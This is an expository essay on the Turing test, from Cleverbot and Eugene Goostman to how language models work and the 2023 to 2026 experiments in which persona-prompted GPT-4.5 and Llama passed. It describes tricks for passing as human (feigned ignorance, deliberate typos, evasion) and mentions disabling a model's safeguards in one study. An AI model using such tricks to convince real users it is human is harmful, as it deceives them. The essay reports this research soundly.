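Cleverbot, by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, stored what people typed to it on the web and replied with something a person had once said at a similar point in another conversation. It is probably the closest anyone has come to building Block's machine with its stored conversations. Because the lines came from many people, its replies might describe it as a man and a minute later as a woman.

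At a festival in Guwahati, India, in 2011, volunteers held four-minute conversations with either Cleverbot or a person while an audience watched. Voters judged Cleverbot human 59.3% of the time and the real people 63.3%. Converting these figures to a three-party test, with the same bell-curve assumptions as before, gives Cleverbot a win rate of about 47%, which would be astonishing for 2011. The estimate is unreliable because the 1,334 votes covered only about thirty conversations, and most voters had asked no questions themselves.

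A team of Russian and Ukrainian programmers began developing the chatbot Eugene Goostman in 2001. It relied on its persona, a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who wrote English as a second language. At the Royal Society in London in June 2014, it fooled 10 of 30 interrogators (33%) in five-minute conversations. It had fooled 29% of interrogators at a similar event two years earlier. With 30 interrogators, fooling one more adds over three percentage points, so the two results hardly differ.

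The boy's age excused his ignorance, and speaking English as a second language excused his odd grammar and misunderstood questions. When a question was too hard, the program made a joke or changed the subject. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it put off answering and asked where he was from. It also told him that a camel has between two and four legs, perhaps three.

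Other programs made deliberate typing errors, as PC Therapist did in 1991. Such errors can help because perfect typing looks mechanical. Lenat noted that some programs in the 2000 contest were immediately recognizable as machines because they typed impossibly fast. He added that typing errors must be ones that human fingers could plausibly make on an ordinary keyboard.

Turing's rules allow all of this. The tricks work best in a short test because an interrogator who gets an evasive answer has little time to ask again. Each trick also reduces what the machine has to do. An interrogator who believes she is talking to a child with limited English, for example, will accept answers she would reject from an adult native speaker.

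Kurzweil refused to count Goostman's result as a pass, although a pass would have helped his side of the argument. He objected to the short conversations and to the character, which he thought lowered the standard. When he tried the program, he found that it repeated itself and did not keep track of the conversation. He asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if it held two and he added two more. The program replied that it had forgotten the exact number and reminded him that he had not said where he lived. Kurzweil kept to his forecast of 2029.

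### Why the work did not add up

Cyc is the closest test of Turing's first suggestion, which was to program the machine by hand over 3,000 person-years. It received about two-thirds of that labour and ran on computers with far more storage than Turing thought necessary, but it could never hold a conversation. This is strong evidence against writing the knowledge by hand, and it supports Turing's preference for a machine that learns. The chatbots are weaker evidence, because hobbyists and small teams built most of them, and a prize of a few thousand dollars could not pay for a large effort.

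A chatbot rule written for questions about camels doesn't help with questions about spiders. Cyc could combine its entries, but to use them in conversation it first had to translate ordinary English into logic, and it never did this well enough to read widely and add to its own knowledge. Faster computers could not fix either problem; ELIZA, for example, would give the same replies in less time.

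These particular methods needed more than additional rules, so anyone who said otherwise in 1966 or 1984 was wrong. This does not show that engineering had failed, because hand-written rules were never the only known method. The statistical methods used in speech recognition, for example, could improve with more data without more rules. Cleverbot took a small step in this direction by reusing what people had typed, but it could only repeat their sentences, not compose new ones.

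## How language models reached the test, and which parts were new

Unlike Cleverbot, a language model can compose new sentences, because it builds each reply from tokens, which are common words or parts of longer words. At every step, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that passed the short test, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

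### Predicting the next word

This way of producing text is slightly older than Turing's article. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, imitated English using only a book. He picked a word at random, turned to another page, read until he met the same word, and wrote down the next word. By repeating this, he produced a passage that begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer", which makes sense for a few words at a time. In 1951 he published experiments in which people guessed a text letter by letter. In one passage of 129 letters, the first guess was right 89 times.

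To train a language model, builders show it real text and score the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The score is called the loss:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Suppose the text continues with "cup of tea" and the model gave these three words probabilities of 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69, so the loss is their average, 0.77. If the model had given "tea" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would be 2.07. Being confidently wrong is expensive, and only a model that predicted every token with certainty would reach zero. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the same quantity as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text. (Jared Kaplan is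 the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.)

The model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, then repeats this on more text. Backpropagation finds the right direction for every parameter in a single pass, working backwards through the network from the error in the output. Testing the parameters one at a time would take a separate run for each, which is impractical when there are 405 billion. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it for neural networks in 1986.

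Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal combined the two ideas in a neural language model, which they presented at a conference in 2000 and described fully in 2003. Their network learned a list of numbers for each word, and words used in similar ways ended up with similar lists. A network trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" could therefore give a reasonable probability to "A dog was running in a room", even if that sentence was not in its training text. An n-gram program cannot generalise in this way because it only counts runs of words. The example is a small case of the generalising that a machine needs, as Shieber's count of possible conversations shows.

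Prediction can teach a network more than which words sound alike. If a text breaks off after "The trophy would not go into the suitcase because the suitcase was too", a model lowers its loss by expecting "small" and not "big". Nobody has to write a rule about trophies or containers, because learning any regularity that helps to predict the text lowers the loss, whether it concerns grammar, the sizes of things or how people react to an insult.

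### The attention step

Bengio's network used only a few preceding words. The LSTM, a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, could in principle use many more. It processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. But each update to the summary can erase details from earlier in a conversation, and training is slow because the steps must be computed in order.

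The transformer, which eight researchers at Google described in 2017, has no running summary. It represents each token by a long list of numbers (16,384 of them in Llama 3.1 405B) and lets every token draw directly on the earlier ones. From each token's list it computes three shorter lists. The *query* describes what sort of earlier token would be useful at this point, the *key* describes what sort of token this one is, and the *value* holds the information that later tokens can take from it. The model compares the current query q with each earlier key kⱼ by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, which gives q·kⱼ. It then turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

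weight of token j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / (the sum of the same expression over all available tokens)

Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing with that length. The output is the average of the values, using these weights.

Take the unfinished sentence "Maria lives in Rome and speaks". Suppose that at "speaks" the scores after division are 2 for "Rome", 1 for "Maria" and 0 for "lives", and ignore the other words. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output consists mostly of the value for "Rome", which is what the model needs in order to make "Italian" likely. (The scores are invented, but a trained model arrives at its own in this way.)

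Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which performs this attention step 128 times in parallel. Each of the 128 has its own learned queries, but groups of 16 share keys and values to save memory. The layer then processes each token separately. In a Turing test, attention gives the model direct access to what the interrogator asked two questions ago. Attention also makes training much faster, because a transformer can process all the tokens of a passage at the same time, and graphics chips are good at doing many multiplications at once.

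Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio had added attention to a recurrent network for translation three years earlier, in 2014. The Google researchers showed that the recurrent part was unnecessary.

### What a larger model buys

In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Kaplan published scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as builders add parameters, text and computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version that researchers at DeepMind proposed in 2022:

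L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because people's next words are never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added because the model and the text are finite.

DeepMind's fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens should have a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. With ten times as many of both, the loss should be 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13. The avoidable part of the loss, which is the part above 1.69, falls by half, from 0.89 to 0.44. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computation. Other researchers get different constants. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin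 of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained much smaller models on other text, and in their fit a hundredfold increase in computation removes only about a third of the avoidable loss.

These formulas provide evidence that Turing and Kurzweil lacked, a measured curve for a method that can produce conversation. Builders can use them to estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. The 2020 formulas led builders to make models too large and train them on too little text. The 2022 work corrected this by finding that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change alone cuts the computation needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of their time. The formulas describe how well models predict text, though, and nobody has published a comparable formula for win rates.

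### From predicting text to holding a conversation

A model trained only to predict text will continue whatever it receives. If someone types a question, it may add four more, as though it were writing an exam paper. Builders therefore train it further on examples of good conversations and then on human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer, and a second network learns to give each reply a score r that fits their choices:

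probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted probability is 88%. The builders then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The formula for the predicted probability dates from 1952 or earlier. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers used this kind of training in 2017 to teach programs simple physical skills and video games. OpenAI applied it on a large scale in 2022 to train models to follow written instructions.

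Training on choices between two replies resembles the rewards and punishments that Turing planned for his child machine. It also has the limit he pointed out, because a million such choices carry at most a million bits of information. Most of what the model knows must therefore come from the text it was trained on, which serves the same purpose as Turing's "unemotional" channels. Feedback mainly affects which of its abilities the model uses, and when.

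The later training can still make a large difference. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists several OpenAI models' loss after their first stage of training and their scores on an index of general ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, which has passed the Turing test, had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored only 137. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. These scores measure skill at tasks, so they do not show which model would be the best witness.

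Training on feedback produces an assistant that readily identifies itself as an AI, which is a drawback in the imitation game. Jones and Bergen dealt with this by writing a persona prompt, which is text the model receives before the conversation begins. The prompt changes none of the parameters, but every prediction depends on it, just as "speaks" depended on "Rome". They used it to instruct the model to respond as a young, fairly introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The model also received the instructions given to the human players, a description of the screen, and news from after its training had ended. A separate program delayed each message according to its length.

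Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models, and their models did not pass reliably without it. They argue that relying on a prompt does not undermine the result, since every program needs some instructions and builders could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems right as far as foundations are concerned. The makers of Eugene Goostman also wrote their character by trial and error, and a 13-year-old learning English has far more excuses for mistakes than the student-age English speaker in this prompt.

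### Which parts were known

The table applies the rule that a method is known once somebody has it working in a form that others can copy and improve.

| Part | Date | Known in 1950? | Known in 2002? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing text by predicting the next word | Shannon, 1948–1951 | Yes | Yes |
| Training many-layered networks by backpropagation | 1970–1986 | No | Yes |
| Neural language model | 2000–2003 | No | Barely |
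| Transformer | 2017 | No | No |
| Training on people's preferences between outputs | 2017–2022 | No | No |
| Scaling laws for language models | 2020 | No | No |
| Steering a general model with a written prompt | About 2020 | No | No |

Turing therefore had the computer and the basic idea of prediction, but almost nothing else that was needed. When Kurzweil and Kapor made their bet in 2002, neural networks that learn to predict words had just appeared, but they handled only short contexts and small collections of text. The two sides can reasonably disagree about whether the advances between 2002 and 2020 were engineering progress or new foundations.

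None of the parts came from reverse engineering the brain. Artificial neurons are loosely based on what people knew about nerve cells in the 1940s, and the transformer's design did not come from brain scans. Kurzweil deserves some credit for expecting massively parallel, self-organising systems, but developers did not build them the way he expected.

The builders did not have a theory of meaning or of explanation either. The nearest thing is perhaps linguists' observation in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. This helps explain why Bengio's lists of numbers work, but not how a speaker arrives at a sensible reply, which the critics thought builders would have to understand first.

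### The old estimates and a machine that passed

Turing expected the game to need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage. At 16 bits for each parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up

405 × 10^9 × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^12 bits

This is about 6,500 times his figure. Builders can store parameters with less precision, but even at 4 bits each, the model would still be 1,600 times his figure.

Turing was more wrong about speed, which he thought probably needed no improvement. To produce one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 8.1 × 10^11 operations in total. *LIMINAL* (2025), an analysis of how fast such models can run, also counts two operations for each pair of numbers. Comparing queries with keys adds only about 2% in a conversation of 2,000 tokens. A computer that performed 1,000 operations a second, roughly the speed of the Manchester machines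 of Turing's time, would need almost 26 years for each token.

Kurzweil's estimate was too high for conversation. At ten tokens a second, faster than most people type, the model needs about 8 × 10^12 operations a second, about 2,500 times less than the 2 × 10^16 he allowed for a brain. For training, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A machine running at Kurzweil's figure would take about 60 years to perform them, and would have to be about 240 times faster to finish in 90 days. So growth in computing power mattered much more for training the model than for running it.

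The amount of text is also far greater than Turing supposed. Dividing the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used in training by six times the model's 405 billion parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens. At Meta's figure of 3.94 characters per token for English, that is roughly ten trillion words, ten times the collection Google counted in 2006. A person taking in 30,000 words a day would need about 900,000 years to get through it. Turing had assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. In one respect it took less, because people had already written the text for other reasons.

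These comparisons don't establish how much storage a machine needs to pass, because Llama 3.1 405B is only one machine that passed and may be much larger than necessary. Many of its parameters presumably serve other purposes, such as writing software. Turing's storage figure could still be closer to the minimum than 6.5 × 10^12 is, although no model small enough to fit it is known to have passed.

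### Dividing progress between computation and methods

Several groups have tried to work out how much of the improvement in language models came from more computation and how much from better methods. They usually measure a better method by how much it reduces the computation needed to reach the same loss, so a design that needs half as much counts as a twofold gain.

Ho and colleagues fitted a modified scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Extending that trend over the nine years from 2014, they estimated that better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of about 22,000, while the computation builders actually used grew about a million-fold. That is roughly 14 doublings from methods and 20 from computation. The estimate for methods is very uncertain, since their range for the halving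 time runs from about 5 to 14 months, which over nine years gives a gain between about 200-fold and three-million-fold. They estimated the transformer's own contribution at about sevenfold (range 3 to 46), equivalent to less than two years of ordinary progress in methods.

Gundlach and colleagues got a very different answer for the transformer by running experiments. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same kind of text. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a rather poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the two curves to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that replacing LSTMs with early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. This accounts for 72% of all the gains they could identify, again counted in doublings. Most other changes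 they tested reduced computation by less than a factor of two each, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a total factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes together achieved 7.9.

The two results differ mainly because Ho and colleagues give the transformer a fixed proportional advantage in loss in their main model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues let its advantage in computation grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are better suited to the question, but they used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

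When one method's advantage over another grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of growing transformers whose methods improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but show no improvement when measured against an ordinary transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI companies probably avoid most of this problem by measuring their progress every few months.

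More recent evidence points towards better methods as a source of progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. The evaluation group METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, and AP reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the reason. Models had already passed the short test by then, so this evidence is more relevant to later progress than to how they passed.

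Such divisions are a poor guide to whether a foundation was missing. "Methods" includes both new principles and slightly better learning rates, so a large total could consist entirely of small adjustments. The starting point matters even more. Both studies begin with neural networks that already learned to predict words by backpropagation, so those two inventions get no credit, although none of the later computation would have helped without them.

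### Missing foundation or refinement

Scaling experiments are better evidence than novelty that the transformer was a missing foundation. If it were merely a refinement, an older network should stay a fixed distance behind as both get more computation. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the distance grows. Even if the factor stayed at its 2023 value of 352, an LSTM that predicted text as well as Llama 3.1 405B would take more than 10^28 operations to train, over a hundred times the computation used to train most Claude models of 2026. This comes close to "could not be reached," if that means with hardware that somebody could build.

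They can make a similar argument about learning from raw text. In 2002 hardly anyone expected a single network, trained only to predict the next word of everything people had written, to become the basis for a machine that converses on any subject. In 2009 Halevy, Norvig and Pereira still advised against relying on learned abstractions, and Sutton admitted he was surprised by how well neural networks handled language. Experts did not foresee this principle, and it made the decisive difference once somebody tried it on a large scale, so it is a reasonable candidate for a foundation.

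The opposing argument begins with the parts' older origins. Shannon generated text by prediction in 1948, backpropagation was in wide use by the late 1980s, and attention started as an addition to a recurrent network. Ho and colleagues note that recurrent networks also follow scaling laws, so the older method kept improving with size but needed more computation. The computation used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a factor of 352 equals only about four years of growth. Without transformers, developers might have reached the same result somewhat later, perhaps with one of the newer recurrent designs that Gundlach and colleagues left out of their comparison.

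Compared with what existed in 1950, the methods were clearly new foundations, because nobody then had a practical way to train a network with many layers. The comparison with 2002 is closer. A network that learns from ordinary text by predicting it already existed in a small working form, which favours refinement. But an LSTM would need several hundred times as much computation as a transformer, a serious obstacle that seems too large to dismiss as a matter of price. The transformer was probably a new foundation in practice and a refinement in theory. The most direct check would be to train a very large LSTM on the same text, give it the same feedback and persona prompt, and enter it in a three-party test. It might do better than its loss would lead us to expect, since no one knows how low the loss has to be to pass.

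By 2020 there was much less left to discover. The main thing still missing was a reliable way to turn a language model into a conversational partner, which OpenAI supplied in 2022 by scaling up a training method from 2017. Meta describes Llama 3.1 405B as a standard transformer with a few small modifications, and attributes its improvement over earlier Llama models mainly to better data and larger scale.

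## Experiments with language models from 2023 to 2026

Researchers began running Turing tests on conversational language models on a large scale in 2023. Most of the early experiments were two-party tests.

### The early two-party tests

The largest experiment was "Human or Not", an online game in which players chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a language model. According to *Who are you?* (2026), a study of models that imitate particular people, more than 1.5 million people played. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi et al., 2026) reports that the designers gave the models backstories, slang and deliberate imperfections, and had some of them leave mid-game. Players had to take strict turns and keep their messages short, so they had little chance to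 press a partner who dodged a question.

Jones and Bergen then ran a public test of GPT-4 with conversations of about five minutes. With the best prompt, interrogators judged the model to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that in a later experiment by Jones, Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 54%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, reached 77%.

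If the 67% figure replaces the invented 80% in the earlier bell-curve calculation, GPT-4's expected win rate in a three-party test rises from about 30% to about 40%, which is still too low to pass.

### A thousand five-minute games

For their three-party study, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 paid participants from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Everyone played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Each interrogator faced four machines: Llama 3.1 405B with the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, one of those two models without the prompt, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o.

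The interrogator always wrote first, and nobody could send two messages in a row or write more than 300 characters at a time. After five minutes at most, the interrogator chose the witness she thought was human, rated her confidence and gave a reason. She did not learn whether she was right. Half the conversations had eight messages or fewer, which is about four questions and four replies.

After excluding some participants, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The table gives each machine's win rate.

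| Machine | Students | Paid participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt did better than it needed to pass. Interrogators chose it as the human almost three times as often as they chose the real person. They can only judge each witness against their own ideas of how people and machines write, and a machine can match their idea of a person better than a particular person does. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done equally well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

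The students did better than the paid participants against every machine. For Llama with the persona prompt, the difference was 19 percentage points, too large to explain by chance. Jones and Bergen think the students may have benefited from what they had in common with the human witnesses, which let them ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. The students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the paid participants asked more about emotions and more often tried to get a witness to say something taboo. But the choice of question cannot explain much of the gap, because the students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies.

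The persona may also have made a difference. The students were 21 on average, so the machine was imitating one of their peers and being compared with a real one. The paid participants were 39 on average, and few of them had probably had much recent practice at telling a real 19-year-old from an imitation. However, age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict accuracy within the two groups.

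### Why the experiment needed ELIZA

A machine passes if its win rate is not detectably below 50%. Interrogators who decided by tossing a coin would give any machine a 50% win rate, so a pass means little unless the same interrogators can recognise a worse machine. ELIZA, the keyword-matching program from the 1960s, provided this check, and it won far fewer than half its games in both groups.

ELIZA still won almost a quarter of its games, which raises the question of how much guessing there was. Suppose interrogators guessed in some share of the games and recognised ELIZA in all the others. ELIZA would win half of the guessed games, so a win rate of 23% means guessing in 46% of games. If guessing was equally common against the other machines, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt must have won about 93% of the games in which interrogators paid attention:

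(0.73 − 0.23) / 0.54 ≈ 0.93

The same calculation for GPT-4.5 without the persona prompt gives about 24%. Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it can raise a poor machine's win rate, but not to 73%.

Interrogators probably guessed less often than this. Many who chose ELIZA gave a reason, for example that it was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. They were paying attention, but they expected an AI to behave like a modern assistant, and ELIZA does not.

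Llama's result depends much more on the check. It won 49 of 108 games against students. The 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 36% to 55%, so it may have been level with the students or somewhat behind them. For GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, the interval is entirely above 50% in both groups.

### Fifteen minutes

To allow more than four questions, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a fifteen-minute limit and did not let interrogators finish early. The 205 paid participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

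GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Llama's was not significant.

The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. Llama had won 65% of its five-minute games against paid participants. With the longer limit, its win rate was nine points lower and ELIZA's was about eleven points lower, but either drop could be due to chance. In the five-minute games, interrogators were also more accurate against Llama when the game lasted longer, but in the fifteen-minute games the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. GPT-5's 59% is well below GPT-4.5's 76% with similar participants, but the model and the time limit both changed, so their effects cannot be separated.

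### What interrogators asked

Turing's specimen questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Interrogators in the five-minute games mostly made small talk, asking about the witness's day or job in 61% of games. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the screen, in 13%. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because many interrogators used several strategies in one game.)

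Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to make the model abandon its instructions, but few did either. Such messages may take a model outside the kinds of conversation it learned from, or the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least useful.

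When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27% of games) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Some said only that they could tell. Their verdicts were most accurate when they considered how directly a witness dealt with questions, or when they chose a witness as the human because it did not know something. A language model knows far more than any one person, so to imitate a person well it has to appear not to know some things, much as Turing's machine had to make mistakes in arithmetic.

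### Three-party tests that the machine failed

Jones and Bergen mention two earlier three-party experiments in which interrogators identified the machine at least about nine times out of ten. In one, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. Guessing would produce nine or more correct verdicts only about 1% of the time, so the interrogators were almost certainly not just guessing, although ten games are too few to show how reliably they could identify the machine. They reported that they recognized it because it answered more intelligently than the person. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that the model failed, which he thinks rests on rigid criteria and limited data.

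The other experiment tested GPT-4 Turbo with no time limit. It also included the game between a man and a woman, which Turing's own criterion uses as the comparison. All but one participant identified the machine.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) reported another failure in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, a large set of experiments published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes a live test on mobile phones in which an interrogator put up to twenty questions to a person and to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The interrogators were right every time. The model sometimes refused a question and identified itself as an AI, and it discussed advanced chemistry and physics too easily. The length and timing of its replies still differed from a person's after the researchers had tried to adjust them.

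In another experiment by the same group, people only read finished conversations and judged which speakers were human. They correctly identified people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, an average of about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 passed for human more often than most of the other models in this version. The live test differed in several ways, including the choice of topics, but much of the difference in results is probably because an interrogator can choose questions to expose the machine, while a reader sees only what the speakers happened to say.

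Zhang and colleagues then replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 3 70B and disabled its safeguards. In 188 new trials with 28 people, interrogators no longer identified the machine every time, though they did better with more questions.

Di Maio and colleagues tried a group version of the test called TuringHotel. Four participants chatted for three minutes, and each then said which of the others were human. The experiment involved 17 people and 19 artificial participants, which ran on four fairly small open models with at most about 20 billion parameters. People scored 72%, which is hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted only if it was right about everyone in the room, in which case guessing would score 12.5%. But they also report that people found 66% of the humans, and that only half of those they labelled human really were. If the 72% counts individual labels, these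 figures imply that calling everybody a machine would also have scored 72%.

The machines in TuringHotel wrote noticeably differently from people. Their messages were more than three times as long as people's, which averaged about five words. They also sent more messages and made about half as many spelling mistakes.

The differences between these experiments and Jones and Bergen's study probably explain why the results disagree. All the models that failed were older or smaller than GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, but the instructions seem to matter at least as much as the model. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, lay interrogators identified GPT-4o without a persona 79% of the time. This is most of the way to the nine in ten of the earlier experiments, without better interrogators or longer conversations. More time may explain some of the remaining difference, particularly for GPT-4 Turbo,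 whose interrogators had no time limit. The interrogators matter too, as the gap between students and paid participants shows. Because the experiments differ in so many ways, nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed.

### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to do worse in Finland than in the United States. The training text contains much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard. In earlier imitation games between groups of people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Before the experiment, Segersven and Henttonen registered their prediction that interrogators would identify the machine more often than chance.

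In May 2026, 36 people played the game against ChatGPT 5.2. The interrogator typed a question and saw the human's and the machine's answers at the same moment, so she couldn't use typing speed to tell them apart. After each question she said which answer she thought was human and why, and after at least three questions she gave a final verdict. Each participant was the interrogator in one game and, at the same time, the human witness in another.

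Although the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, interrogators asked only about five questions on average, roughly half as many as in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 (47%) were correct, 16 were wrong, and three were counted as undecided because the interrogators said they were uncertain. The machine therefore passed by the standard Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance. Their evidence is much weaker than Jones and Bergen's, though. With 33 decided verdicts, the interrogators' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. The experiment also had no weak machine like ELIZA to confirm that the interrogators could detect a difference when there was one.

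The verdicts on individual answers are more informative. Segersven and Henttonen scored them with an identification ratio:

ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that every verdict was right, and 0 is the level of chance. Over all 178 questions there were 66 correct verdicts, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided, for a ratio of −0.02. But the ratio varied with what the interrogator relied on:

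| Basis of the verdict | Share of verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A personal self: memories, feelings, tastes | 41% | 0.14 |
| Language: slang, grammar, typing errors | 33% | −0.35 |
| How language models are known to behave | 13% | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

Interrogators who relied on language were wrong much more often than right, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. One interrogator asked what advice each witness would give to their ten-year-old self, and judged the answer with a missing comma and a colloquial form like "gonna" to be the human's. Half the participants relied on language at the start of the game. Relying on knowledge of how models behave seems to have worked best, but that result comes from only 24 verdicts and just misses the usual threshold for statistical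 significance.

These results fit Kapor's argument about experience only loosely. Verdicts based on a personal self were right slightly more often than wrong, while those based on the senses and physical surroundings were no better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model knew the facts and slang of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor would have expected this from a machine that had only read about climbing. The test suggests that people who share an unusual experience may be better at identifying a machine than lay interrogators with no such experience in common.

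### What the persona prompt implies

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 was still told that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It was also given the same background information, including the list of current psychology courses. It won 36% of its games and was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Adding a character and a style of writing doubled its win rate.

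This result supports the engineering side of the disagreement. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its five-minute games with one set of instructions and 73% with another. Nobody retrained the model or gave it a new component between the two conditions, so whatever it needed to win 73% was already in its parameters. Writing better instructions is one of the easiest refinements to make. A failed test is also weak evidence of a missing foundation, because the same model might pass with different instructions. Someone who saw only the 36% result could easily have concluded that GPT-4.5 lacked something basic.

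Defenders of the foundations view can point out that the instructions already stated the goal and the model still did not work out how to reach it, whereas a person does not need to be told which sort of human to be. Jones and Bergen accept that even very capable models cannot easily infer what will look human, and part of the credit for the 73% must go to the people who tried several prompts and picked the best.

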